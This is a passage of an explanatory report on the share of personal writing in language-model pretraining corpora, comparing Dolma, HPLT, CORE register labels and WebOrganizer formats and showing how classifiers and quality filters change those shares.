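These counts matter for privacy but are a poor measure of how much text is personal. The English part of mC4 has roughly one phone number per page, and many of these probably belong to businesses. C4 includes pages from a reverse phone lookup site that generated a separate page for each number. The email addresses in peS2o presumably belong mostly to researchers who put them on their papers. Someone can also write at length about a miscarriage without giving any contact details.

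The counts of repeated text happen to be more useful. Elazar and colleagues listed the most common ten-word sequences in each corpus. One in C4 begins "You can follow any responses to this entry", and one in OSCAR includes "You are commenting using". Both are standard wording from blogging software. OSCAR's most frequent duplicate document, with 1.8 million copies, is a notice that visitors must register before logging in. OSCAR also contains many copies of a help page for the forum program phpBB.

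An auditor could use such phrases to find blogs and forums with little effort, although the researchers did not attempt this. The method would work only on lightly cleaned corpora. Dolma's developers removed repeated paragraphs, which would delete many of these phrases but keep the posts. The method would also match other sites that run on blogging software, such as a candle shop's.

Duplicate documents distort genre shares and are common in some corpora. About half of the documents in RedPajama and more than 60% of those in The Pile, both older multi-source corpora, have at least one exact copy. The Pile's makers repeated some sources on purpose, but RedPajama's most frequent duplicate is a template for plant names, with 213,900 copies.

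Elazar and colleagues also searched for toxic language. Depending on the corpus, a classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, and a word list flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%. Some of the flagged text is angry, but neither method measures grief, affection or fear.

### Later corpora without Reddit or books

The institute has changed its sources several times since. Documentation from Oumi, a platform for training models, lists Reddit as a source of Dolma 1.7, along with additions such as the question site Stack Exchange. The developers left both Reddit and Project Gutenberg out of the pretraining corpus for the next generation, Olmo 2. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a model saw a given text in training, lists the seven parts of that corpus: web pages, academic papers, arXiv papers, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, Wikipedia with Wikibooks,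 and general program code. The web pages are the top 10% of a larger collection ranked by a quality classifier, a kind of filter that the first Dolma avoided.

Some question-and-answer text came back in a second, shorter training stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 1.26 billion tokens of selected Stack Exchange pages among the material for that stage. In that stage, the models trained on samples of 50 to 300 billion tokens.

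Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, has no separate Reddit or book source. Its developers reserved small sources for later training stages, but they kept Wikipedia and Wikibooks at 3.7 billion tokens, fewer than Gutenberg supplied to the first Dolma, and a set of mathematical web pages at 34 billion, far fewer than Reddit supplied. Size therefore can't fully explain the omissions. Reddit may have been left out partly because Pushshift stopped distributing its archive after Reddit changed its terms. Reddit threads and out-of-copyright novels can still enter the corpus as web pages if a crawler reaches them.

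Reddit reappears by name in Olmo 3's second training stage. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers picked academically relevant subreddits and had the language model GPT-4o mini rewrite submissions and their comments as multiple-choice questions. These questions make up 5.9% of that stage's 100 billion tokens. An auditor who classified text by source name would count them as social media, though no Reddit user wrote them in that form.

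The Dolma 3 developers sorted one source, the PDFs, by type of document for privacy reasons. A language model first flagged PDFs that appeared to contain sensitive personal details. A second model then described the type of each flagged document, so that the developers could keep research papers that name their authors and remove items such as bank statements. This filtering removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that point. The web pages, a much larger source, received only topic labels and quality scores.

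### Pool and training mix

A source table can describe either the pool, meaning all the text that developers collected and cleaned, or the mix that a model trains on. Soldaini and colleagues don't recommend a particular mix for the first Dolma. They tested four, in which books made up 0 to 2% of the tokens. None of the four included Reddit, because that part of the corpus wasn't ready in time. The 2.9% Reddit share therefore describes the pool, and not necessarily the mix that any model trained on.

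The Allen Institute for AI publishes the Dolma 3 pool and mix separately, and warns on the *Dolma 3 Pool* page that Olmo 3 was not trained on the pool. Web pages make up 87% of the pool's tokens and about 76% of the mix's. The pool has 9.67 billion web documents and the mix has at most 3.15 billion, so at least two-thirds of the collected pages were not used to train the model.

The developers chose the topic proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would perform best on a set of test tasks. Within each topic, they ranked pages by quality score and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In one example, they leave out the bottom 40% of the text and include the top 5% seven times.

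Filtering and repeating text by quality score can change a register's share a great deal even if the topics stay in proportion. Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens, of which 10 billion come from diaries. Of these diary tokens, 6 billion score in the bottom 40% for quality and the other 4 billion in the middle 55%. If the developers drop the bottom 40%, use the middle 55% once and use the top 5% seven times, the mix contains 55 + 35 = 90 billion tokens. Diaries account for 4 billion of these, so their share falls from 10% to 4.4%. To do the same calculation for the real corpus, an auditor would need to know how many diary tokens fall in each quality group.

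## Register labels from corpus linguistics: CORE and HPLT

To count diaries, an auditor needs a label for every page, and website and source names aren't enough to assign one. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, had already developed a scheme for labeling ordinary web pages by register. A consortium of European universities and companies now uses a version of it to label HPLT, its collection of web corpora in nearly 200 languages.

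### The Corpus of Online Registers of English

In early studies of web genres, researchers usually began with a list of genres and then looked for matching pages. In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) note that this gave a selective picture of the web and that programs trained on such collections did poorly on ordinary crawled text.

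The linguists Jesse Egbert, Douglas Biber and Mark Davies built the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which they described in 2015, by sampling web pages first and then basing the categories on what they found. They collected the pages by searching Google for very common three-word sequences. Almost any kind of writing can contain a phrase like "one of the", so these searches return something close to a random sample of the pages that Google would show.

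Four workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then read each page and classified it using a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. They first assigned the page to one of eight main registers, which *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) lists as narrative, opinion, how-to, interactive discussion, informational description, informational persuasion, lyrical and spoken. They could then choose among 44 subregisters, such as recipe or sermon. A page that fitted no subregister kept only its main register. A label was final if at least two of the four workers chose it.

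At least three of the four Mechanical Turk workers agreed on 69% of the texts. Trained experts later labelled Finnish, French and Swedish pages by the same scheme, and they agreed on 80%, 78% and 84% of the pages that two of them had labelled. The gap between workers and experts is probably wider than the difference between these percentages. If each worker had a 72% chance of choosing the right label for any page, at least three of four would choose it 69% of the time, but two workers would both choose it only 52% of the time. This calculation treats all pages as equally hard, which they aren't, and the experts could give a page two labels.

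The table below groups CORE's published counts by main register. The indented rows are parts of the row above them.

| Register | Texts | Share of texts | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 17,692 | 36.4% | 30.1% |
| – News reports and news blogs | 10,399 | 21.4% | 16.0% |
| – Personal blogs | 2,957 | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| – Sports reports | 2,938 | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| – Travel blogs | 371 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
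| – Short stories, history and other narrative | 1,027 | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Opinion | 9,983 | 20.6% | 26.8% |
| – Opinion blogs | 6,104 | 12.6% | 18.3% |
| – Reviews | 1,925 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| – Advice, sermons and other opinion | 1,954 | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Informational description | 8,277 | 17.0% | 19.1% |
| Interactive discussion | 3,156 | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| How-to | 1,518 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 1,490 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
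| Lyrical | 636 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Spoken | 443 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Hybrids | 3,031 | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| Other | 2,343 | 4.8% | 6.8% |

Personal blogs in CORE average 980 words, slightly below the corpus average of 1,090, so their share of the corpus is similar whether measured in texts or words. Opinion blogs average about 1,590 words. CORE contains far more news items than opinion blogs, but the opinion blogs contain more words in total (9.7 million versus 8.5 million).

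No single row covers all personal text, because people write about their own lives in forum threads, opinion blogs and reviews as well as in personal blogs. Personal blogs alone make up 6% of CORE's texts, and adding travel blogs, opinion blogs, discussions and reviews raises the share to 30%. The 30% figure overstates the amount of personal text because some opinion blogs are impersonal political commentary, but nobody has published a count showing by how much.

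These shares also describe Google results, which have a different mix of registers from a crawl. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) compares CORE with Finnish, French and Swedish corpora that use the same scheme. Informational persuasion, the register of advertisements and company pages, is among the four most common registers in all three of those corpora but relatively rare in CORE. Henriksson and colleagues attribute most such differences to sampling, because Common Crawl contains more commercial pages and legal notices than Google searches return.

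### Classifiers that give several labels

*Register identification from the unrestricted open Web* (Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues, 2023) tested automatic classifiers on CORE. Classifiers that could give a page several labels worked much better than those that had to choose one. The best model reached an F1 of 68%.

In 2022 the same research group, at the University of Turku, introduced a simplified version of CORE's scheme that leaves out rare and poorly defined categories. Its 25 classes are nine main registers (CORE's eight and a new one for machine-translated text) and 16 subregisters. One subregister, "narrative blog", presumably includes CORE's personal and travel blogs.

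Henriksson and colleagues trained classifiers for this scheme on pages in English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish. CORE supplied 47,853 of the roughly 70,000 pages. The researchers used small collections in 11 other languages only for testing. XLM-R Large, an existing multilingual language model that they trained further on the labelled pages, gave the best balance of speed and accuracy.

In most experiments the model processes only the first 512 tokens of a page, because that is its maximum input length. In most of the languages the median page has 400 to 600 tokens, so the model processes all or most of it. The median English page has around 800, so roughly the last third is cut off. If a customer's long account of an allergic reaction follows a product description, the account may be cut off.

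The model gives each page a separate score between 0 and 1 for each of the 25 classes. During training, a page with a subregister label also carries the label of its parent, so a news report counts as both "news report" and "narrative". If a page scores 0.55 for narrative and 0.42 for opinion, it is a hybrid of the two at the 0.4 threshold for English, a narrative at 0.5, and gets no register label at 0.6.

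The classifier's micro F1 averaged 77% across the five training languages. Micro F1 pools every labelling decision, so common registers such as news influence it far more than rare ones. When Henriksson and colleagues removed pages with uncertain labels, the score rose above 90%. They conclude that the web itself is ambiguous and that a better model would not help much. This is plausible given how often human readers disagree, but an auditor has to label the ambiguous pages too, so 77% is the relevant score.

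Languages that the model has not seen in training are harder. On the 11 test-only languages, F1 ranged from 51% to 82%.

### Errors by register

Razzaghi, Henriksson and Laippala (2026) publish the errors for each register separately in *ParsCORE*. They hand-labelled a sample of Persian pages from HPLT 3.0 under the Turku scheme and tested classifiers on part of it. The classifiers' overall F1 was around 75%, close to the average for the five languages above. A model trained only on the multilingual collection, which has fewer than 70 Persian pages, did slightly better (76%) than one trained only on the new Persian data (72%).

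Precision and recall together show whether a classifier counts too few or too many pages. If $N_{\text{rep}}$ is the number of pages to which it gives a label and $N_{\text{true}}$ the number that belong to the register, both $P\,N_{\text{rep}}$ and $R\,N_{\text{true}}$ equal the number of correct labels, so

$$\frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{rep}}} = \frac{P}{R}$$

The last column below gives a ratio calculated from the published precision and recall. A ratio above 1 means that the classifier undercounts the register.

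| Register | Pages in test | Precision | Recall | F1 | True count ÷ reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 78 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Description with intent to sell | 52 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Lyrical | 50 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Narrative blog | 17 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.1 |
| Interactive discussion | 47 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| Opinion, all kinds | 87 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
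| Opinion blog | 12 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 2.4 |

In this test, the classifier counted about the right number of news and sales pages but undercounted blogs, discussion and opinion. It found 13 of the 17 narrative blogs but only 3 of the 12 opinion blogs. With so few pages, finding two or three more would have changed the last row substantially. The result for opinion as a whole is more reliable because it is based on 87 pages, but it may not carry over to English. Razzaghi and colleagues also did not measure how often two people would have agreed on the Persian labels.

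The sampling results suggest that the 0.4 threshold misses pages in the rarer registers. A first random batch of 1,100 pages contained only 43 with interactive discussion, 28 lyrical ones and 12 with spoken language. To find more, the researchers read about 900 extra pages that HPLT's own classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.4 for an underrepresented register, too low to receive the label. This raised the totals to 190 pages with interactive discussion, 199 lyrical ones and 153 with spoken language.

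Of the 2,000 pages in the full sample, 298 had no usable register. The annotators marked 173 as junk, mostly strings of headlines, and set aside the other 125 because each combined more than three main registers. The scheme gives automatic classifiers no "junk" label, so they must either assign junk pages a register or leave them unlabeled.

### Hybrids

Henriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 25% of web documents combine registers, compared with 6.2% in CORE's published list. That list has rows only for combinations of narrative, opinion and informational description, so other combinations may be counted under "Other".

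Some hybrid pages have separable parts with different purposes. In one of the researchers' examples, a Swedish blogger writes about a breakfast eaten before going out to pick berries, then gives the recipe for the scrambled eggs. In other hybrids, the purposes run through the whole text, as when someone tells the story of a hospital stay to complain about the hospital. A third group combines broad labels, such as narrative and informational description, with no subregister. These pages probably lack the clear features of any register.

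The classifier's main difficulty is telling hybrids from pages with one register. Once a page is known to be a hybrid, naming its registers is easier. Any published share of hybrids therefore depends on the decision the model makes least reliably. Henriksson and colleagues got their highest F1, 79%, by leaving hybrids out of the training data but keeping them in the test data.

In *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation*, Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala try to divide mixed pages instead. Their program splits a page in two where the register appears to change, then repeats this on each part. It needs no examples of correctly divided pages, and they report that labelling the segments is more accurate than labelling whole pages. An auditor could use this method to count the Swedish blogger's account of breakfast as narrative and only the instructions as a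 recipe. It would help less with the hospital complaint, where the same sentences contain both story and opinion.

### X-GENRE and the problem of moving a scheme

In 2023, Taja Kuzman, Igor Mozetič and Nikola Ljubešić introduced X-GENRE, a scheme of nine categories. They merged CORE with two other labelled collections, the Slovenian corpus GINCO and one based on the Functional Text Dimensions scheme. Each page gets one label, and pages that mix genres go into "Other". Henriksson and colleagues report that the X-GENRE classifier reached an F1 of 80%, compared with 75% for CORE's main registers and 66% for its full set of subregisters in the same study.

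A higher score with fewer categories doesn't necessarily mean a better description of a corpus. When Henriksson and colleagues converted their 25 classes to X-GENRE using Kuzman's published rules, they found two conversions hard to justify. General narrative becomes "Prose/Lyrical", though it is closer to informational description. Narrative blogs become "Opinion/Argumentation", though people telling a story about their day often aren't arguing for anything.

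The second conversion loses the category that an audit of personal text needs. CORE has 2,957 personal blogs and 6,104 opinion blogs. If both end up in one class, personal blogs make up about a third of the blogs in it, and even a classifier that assigns X-GENRE labels perfectly can't be used to count them separately.

Classifiers also score lower on pages from another collection. In an earlier study, Kuzman and colleagues reached an F1 of 78% when they trained and tested on GINCO, using 12 genres that correspond to CORE's. A model trained on English machine translations of GINCO's Slovenian pages reached only 63% on CORE. Translation errors may explain part of the drop. Another part probably comes from annotators interpreting similar category names differently, which Henriksson and colleagues describe as a common problem across genre studies. A classifier will therefore probably do worse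 on a new pretraining corpus than its published score suggests, even if the categories have the same names.

### The registers of HPLT's English text

HPLT version 2 draws on two web archives, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) labelled the corpus with the Turku classifier and published the register distribution for English in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. The table compares this distribution with CORE's.

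| Register | CORE texts | HPLT v2 English |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | 17.0% | 27.1% |
| Narrative | 36.4% | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | 3.1% | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Opinion | 20.6% | 5.4% |
| Machine-translated | no such class | 3.3% |
| How-to | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Spoken | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| More than one register | 6.2% | 23.6% |
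| Other, or no register | 4.8% | 2.5% |

The HPLT column sums to 99.8%, so each register's row apparently counts only pages with that one label. That makes the rows minimum figures. If $e_r$ is the share of pages that have register $r$ alone and $m$ the share with several labels, the share of pages that contain $r$ at all, $a_r$, lies in the range

$$e_r \le a_r \le e_r + m$$

The range is 6.5% to 30.1% for interactive discussion, 5.4% to 29.0% for opinion and 18.1% to 41.7% for narrative. The true values can't all be near the top, but the table doesn't show which registers the hybrids combine. Quoting 5.4% as the share of opinion on the English web leaves out every page that combines opinion with another register.

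This probably explains some of the large difference in how much text is labeled opinion in the two corpora. If a classifier labels a blog post both "opinion" and "narrative", the post is counted in the row for several registers instead of the opinion row, while CORE's raters mostly settled on one register. The other large differences, more company pages and less narrative in HPLT, fit what Henriksson and colleagues observed about crawls and Google results.

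The identical 6.5% shares for discussion are a coincidence, because HPLT's share was measured after its developers had removed much of the conversation. They set the extraction program, trafilatura, to leave out comments. This probably removed the comments under blog posts and news stories, though a thread on a dedicated forum can survive as the main text of its page. The developers also discarded pages under 500 characters and pages whose segments averaged fewer than five words, and both rules would remove brief exchanges.

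### News and diaries under one label

The 18% of the corpus labelled narrative includes news and sports reports as well as stories, memoirs and diaries, and news is the largest part. Myntti and colleagues counted the tokens available for each label in a less heavily cleaned version of the same English corpus. They give 545 billion for narrative and 404 billion for its news subregister, or 74%. That would leave 141 billion tokens for sports reports, blogs, short stories and all other narrative.

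In CORE, news makes up 59% of narrative texts, sports reports 17%, and personal and travel blogs 19%. These counts also indicate that texts labeled "narrative" in an HPLT table are mostly reports by journalists or bloggers, usually about events that happened to someone else.

The 74% share of news in narrative text is uncertain because the token counts are inconsistent. Description of a thing or person is a subregister of informational description, so it should have fewer tokens, but Myntti and colleagues list 781 billion for the subregister and 695 billion for the parent without explaining the difference. They may have counted only single-register pages for the parent and all pages for the subregister. They also left out some extremely long documents, most of them informational descriptions, which could account for part of the gap. If the first explanation is right and also applies to narrative,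 narrative text totals more than 545 billion tokens and news makes up less than 74% of it.

The size of the opinion register also depends on the counting method. Its share in the HPLT table is less than a third of narrative's, but Myntti and colleagues list 416 billion tokens of opinion, about three-quarters as much as narrative. Long pages are one likely reason, since opinion blogs were the longest of the common blog types in CORE. Hybrid pages, which combine several registers, may be another reason if the token counts include them. The two versions of the corpus also differ in how strictly the developers cleaned them.

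The token count for narrative blogs, the subregister closest to diaries, would be the most useful number for personal text, but Myntti and colleagues report tokens for only two subregisters, news and description. They picked these because each was large enough to train a model on. WebOrganizer treats the personal blog as a separate format and gives its share directly.

### Registers in other languages

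*HPLT 3.0* uses a retrained classifier to extend the labels to 104 languages. Narrative tends to be the most common main register, and news reports the most common subregister within it. In the larger European languages, informational persuasion equals or exceeds narrative, mainly because of pages that describe something in order to sell it, which are more common in these languages because their markets are larger.

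In version 2, the same two main registers led across languages, except in English, where informational description came first. The leading subregisters, however, were narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles. HPLT's developers think the change comes from deduplication. For version 2, they removed copies only within each crawl, so a page that several crawls visited could appear several times. For version 3, they removed near-copies across all crawls in most languages. As a result, the number of languages with at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia fell from more than 20 to seven.

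A copy can thus come from the crawler as well as from another website. If someone stopped writing a blog in 2014 but left it online, a crawler that returns every few months collects the same posts each time, while a newspaper's front page has changed by then. Deduplication within each crawl keeps these repeats, which makes old blogs look more common than they are. This could explain why blogs led in version 2, but version 3 also includes almost five times as much raw data from Common Crawl, much of it more recent, and uses a different classifier.

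English, Russian and Chinese are exceptions to the new rule. The developers still remove copies in these languages only within each crawl, because removing them across crawls would take too much computation. Any count of personal blogs in the English part of HPLT 3.0 may therefore include the same post up to 57 times, once for each Common Crawl snapshot.

Poor text extraction also limits what the labels can show. Readers who inspected samples of HPLT 3.0 found menu items, truncated sentences or similar debris in an estimated 29% to 43% of the English documents. Debris at the top of a page takes up part of the classifier's input.

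### What registers do to a model's test scores

Myntti and colleagues also tested whether the register of the training text affects a model's performance. They trained small models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from a single register, repeating text when a register had too little. They scored each model by its average accuracy on nine standard multiple-choice tests at the end of training.

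| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| How-to and informational description, hybrids only | 46.5% |
| All of HPLT v2 English, in its natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
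| Machine-translated | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

News scored 2.3 points below narrative as a whole, although most of the narrative text is news. The blogs, stories and other material in the rest of the register may explain the difference, which is another reason to count them separately from news.

Mixtures of registers did better than almost any single register. A mixture of how-to text, descriptions and their hybrids scored 46.6%, and adding opinion raised this to 47.5%, the best result in the study. With narrative also added, the score was 47.2%, and with interactive discussion as well, it was 46.4%. Myntti and colleagues think discussion may have made the model worse at the tests or only displaced more useful text, since each new register reduced the proportion of the others. They trained one model on each mixture, so a gap of a few tenths of a point could also be due to chance.

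The tests cover school science, physical common sense, sentence completion, general knowledge and similar skills. Models trained on how-to text did especially well on the physical questions, and those trained on informational description on the science exams. Only one test, Social IQa, concerns social situations. Models trained on narrative or opinion were among the better ones on it, but no model improved by more than about three percentage points during training, so the test is a weak way to compare registers.

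None of the nine tests requires a model to follow a conversation, comfort someone or write a poem. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge this for lyrical text, attributing its low score partly to the choice of tests. The same objection applies to discussion. A forum thread where strangers help someone through a bereavement contains few answers to science questions, so a developer who chose registers by these scores would have a reason to leave it out.

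## WebOrganizer and Essential-Web: shares of blogs, shops, comments and manuals

The register table for HPLT's English text counts diaries and news reports together as narrative. WebOrganizer, by Wettig and colleagues, gives personal blogs their own category, one of 24 formats that also include comment sections and product pages. In the 200-billion-token web corpus they measured, personal blogs had the largest share, with 22.9% of the tokens. That was about twice the share of product pages and nearly 40 times the share of technical documentation.

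### Choosing the 24 formats

Wettig and colleagues started with existing ways of sorting websites, including the volunteer-run directory Curlie, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's classification. They drafted broad definitions and had the language model Llama-3.1-405B label a sample of Common Crawl pages. They read the labels, revised the definitions and repeated the labeling until they had 24 topics and 24 formats. They wanted a list short enough for a person to take in, with a reasonable amount of text in every category.

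Some revisions depended on what a language model can infer from a page's address and text. For example, the researchers merged comment sections and discussion forums because the model often could not tell them apart with confidence. The merged label is easier to apply consistently, but it covers both threads where people discuss their own divorces and one-line reactions to a football result.

Other rules cover borderline cases. A company's blog post counts as organisational news, and a newspaper interview counts as a transcript. The instructions also specify that "/blog/" in a URL doesn't make a page a personal blog.

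WebOrganizer defines a personal blog as "written by an individual typically relating personal experiences and opinions". That covers the daughter who wrote about her father's stroke, and probably also a man who posts regularly about monetary policy. CORE counts personal, travel and opinion blogs separately. Together they make up 24% of its words, close to WebOrganizer's 22.9%, but personal and travel blogs account for only a quarter of that share. If the same ratio held in WebOrganizer's corpus, which nobody has checked, blogs about the writer's own life would make up about 6% of the tokens.

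### From definitions to labels

For each page, the large model received the URL, up to 50,000 characters of text and the 24 category definitions, lettered A to X. It also received five worked examples, each a page that could fit two categories, with an explanation of the right choice. The researchers shuffled the definitions and examples for every page because language models tend to favour options in certain positions.

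The model produced a single letter, and its probabilities for the 24 letters became the training labels for the small classifier. This classifier can process 8,192 tokens of a page, 16 times as many as the Turku classifier used for HPLT, so it is less likely to miss the end of a long page.

The 200 billion tokens came from a pool of 1.64 trillion that another project had extracted from Common Crawl. Wettig and colleagues applied rule-based filters and removed duplicates, which cut the pool by about 88%. They measured the shares before applying a quality filter.

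Every page counts under its most probable format only. If page $i$ has $L_i$ tokens and the classifier gives format $f$ the probability $p_i(f)$, the published share corresponds to

$$s_f = \frac{\sum_i L_i\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[f = \arg\max_g p_i(g)\right]}{\sum_i L_i}$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if $f$ is the most probable format and 0 otherwise. An auditor could instead add up the probabilities themselves:

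$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{\sum_i L_i\,p_i(f)}{\sum_i L_i}$$

The two formulas can give very different results for ambiguous pages. If the classifier rates each of 100 equally long pages as 40% likely to be a personal blog, 35% nonfiction and 25% a listicle, the first formula counts all 100 as blogs, and the second counts the equivalent of 40. Wettig and colleagues report only shares from the first formula.

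### The shares

The table lists all 24 formats. The "Group" column, which is not part of WebOrganizer, sorts them into technical, commercial, narrative, conversational and personal text.

| Format | What it includes | Group | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Blog | An individual's posts about experiences and opinions | Personal | 22.9% |
| Product Page | Descriptions and promotion of goods, services or courses | Commercial | 11.5% |
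| News Article | Journalists' reports on current events | Narrative | 9.0% |
| Comment Section | Comments under articles, discussion forums | Conversational | 8.3% |
| Content Listing | Site maps, catalogues, search results | Other | 7.9% |
| Nonfiction Writing | Professional writers' essays, profiles, obituaries, memoirs | Narrative | 6.6% |
| Knowledge Article | Neutral articles from Wikipedia or similar sources | Technical | 3.6% |
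| Tutorial | Recipes, repair instructions, online lessons | Technical | 3.6% |
| News (Org.) | Press releases, organisations' blog posts | Commercial | 3.4% |
| Listicle | "Top 10" articles | Other | 3.1% |
| Academic Writing | Research papers, abstracts, theses | Technical | 2.7% |
| Audio Transcript | Interviews, speeches, podcasts, film dialogue | Conversational | 2.5% |
| Spam / Ads | Short advertisements, strings of search keywords | Commercial | 2.2% |
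| Structured Data | Tables, glossaries, databases | Technical | 2.1% |
| Creative Writing | Stories, novel chapters, poems, song lyrics | Narrative | 1.9% |
| User Review | Reviews on sites such as Yelp | Personal | 1.9% |
| About (Org.) | An organisation's description of itself | Commercial | 1.7% |
| About (Personal) | An individual's introduction or profile | Personal | 1.1% |
| Truncated | Incomplete or paywalled pages, video descriptions | Other | 0.9% |
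| Q&A Forum | Sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange | Conversational | 0.8% |
| Customer Support | Troubleshooting guides | Technical | 0.8% |
| Documentation | Programming manuals, source code | Technical | 0.6% |
| Legal Notices | Terms of service, privacy policies | Other | 0.6% |
| FAQ | Lists of common questions with answers | Technical | 0.4% |

Several of the group assignments are debatable. "Technical" covers reference and instructional text, so it includes recipes. "Commercial" includes everything that organisations publish about themselves, even universities and charities. News is in "narrative", as in CORE, because it reports events. Transcripts are in "conversational" because many record conversations, although a lecture has one speaker. Reviews are in "personal" because reviewers describe their own experiences, such as a meal or a hotel stay.

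The next table shows how much each group depends on these choices.

| Group | Share | Share under a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 25.9% | 35.0% with comment sections and Q&A forums |
| Commercial | 18.8% | 26.7% with content listings, many of which are shop catalogues |
| Narrative | 17.5% | 1.9% with creative writing alone |
| Technical | 13.8% | 3.3% with academic writing and documentation alone |
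| Conversational | 11.6% | 9.1% without transcripts |
| Other | 12.5% | 4.6% without content listings |

The estimate for narrative varies most. The share of stories in the corpus could be 1.9% or 17.5%, and both figures leave out the many blog posts that tell a story.

### Accuracy and missing human checks

The classifier's reported accuracy of 91.8% leaves out the 21% of test pages on which the large model was less than 75% confident, and Wettig and colleagues give no figure for those. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on those pages, its accuracy on all pages is

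$$0.79 \times 0.918 + 0.21\,a \approx 0.725 + 0.21\,a$$

If the classifier matched the large model on half of the uncertain pages, for example, its overall accuracy would be 83%. There are almost as many uncertain pages as apparent blogs. If many of the uncertain pages lie on the border between blogs and professional essays, the 22.9% blog share could be wrong by several percentage points in either direction.

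Accuracy also varies by format. Among the confident pages, it was 80.5% for the worst format, which the researchers don't name. A version of the classifier that used only the page's text, not its address, reached 88.9% overall, so an auditor using it on a corpus without addresses should expect more errors.

The large model's labels can change between runs. When Wettig and colleagues reran it with the definitions and examples in a different order, it gave the same format on 97% of the pages it had labeled confidently. Some of the small classifier's apparent mistakes are therefore on pages that the large model might have labeled differently on another run.

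None of these figures measures how well the labels match human judgement. The researchers read many of the model's labels while revising the definitions, and would probably have noticed if it had been labelling shops as blogs. But they report no test comparing the model's labels with ones people assigned independently. The closest evidence comes from Essential AI, a company that reused WebOrganizer's formats.

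### How two quality filters change the shares

Wettig and colleagues also measured how the shares of each format change when a developer keeps only the pages with the best quality scores. They ranked the pages with two filters and kept the top 30 billion tokens for each, about 15% of the corpus. These selections are smaller than the public datasets that use the same filters, so the effects in those datasets may differ in size.

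The first filter, FineWeb-Edu, scores a page's educational value using a small model trained to imitate a large language model's ratings. The second, DCLM-fasttext, scores how closely a page's words and word pairs resemble a set of example texts. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, the examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from the Reddit forum ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations. Wettig and colleagues describe the examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4.

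The first five rows of the table list the formats in which ordinary people most often write about themselves. The sixth row gives totals that Wettig and colleagues do not publish, calculated by adding up their figures.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| User Review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
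| About (Personal) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| **These five together** | **35.0%** | **22.2%** | **42.6%** |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Audio Transcript | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| News Article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
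| Product Page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Content Listing | 7.9% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

The totals are an upper bound on the personal text in these five formats, because they count every token as personal, including those in a forum answer about a printer driver or the post on monetary policy. The true amount must be lower, but format labels aren't enough to estimate how much lower.

The totals aren't an upper bound for the whole corpus, because they leave out memoirs, which count as nonfiction, and interviews, which count as transcripts. Adding the nonfiction and transcript formats raises the totals to 44.1% before filtering, 37.6% after FineWeb-Edu and 58.7% after DCLM-fasttext. These are much looser upper bounds, because most professional nonfiction is probably not about the writer's own life.

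A format's share can rise even when the filter removes most of its text. Because each filter keeps 15% of the corpus, the fraction of a format that survives is

$$r_f = 0.15 \times \frac{s_f^{\text{after}}}{s_f^{\text{before}}}$$

By this calculation, FineWeb-Edu keeps 11% of personal blog text and DCLM-fasttext keeps 17%. The blog share still rises from 22.9% to 26.0% under DCLM-fasttext, because it discards an even larger fraction of the other text. Of the 70 billion tokens in the five formats together, FineWeb-Edu keeps about 6.7 billion and DCLM-fasttext about 12.8 billion.

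### Why the filters differ

FineWeb-Edu scores text by how much it can teach a student, so a diary entry about a wedding gets a low score, while encyclopedia articles and research papers get high ones. The share of the technical formats as a whole rises from 13.8% to 37.1%.

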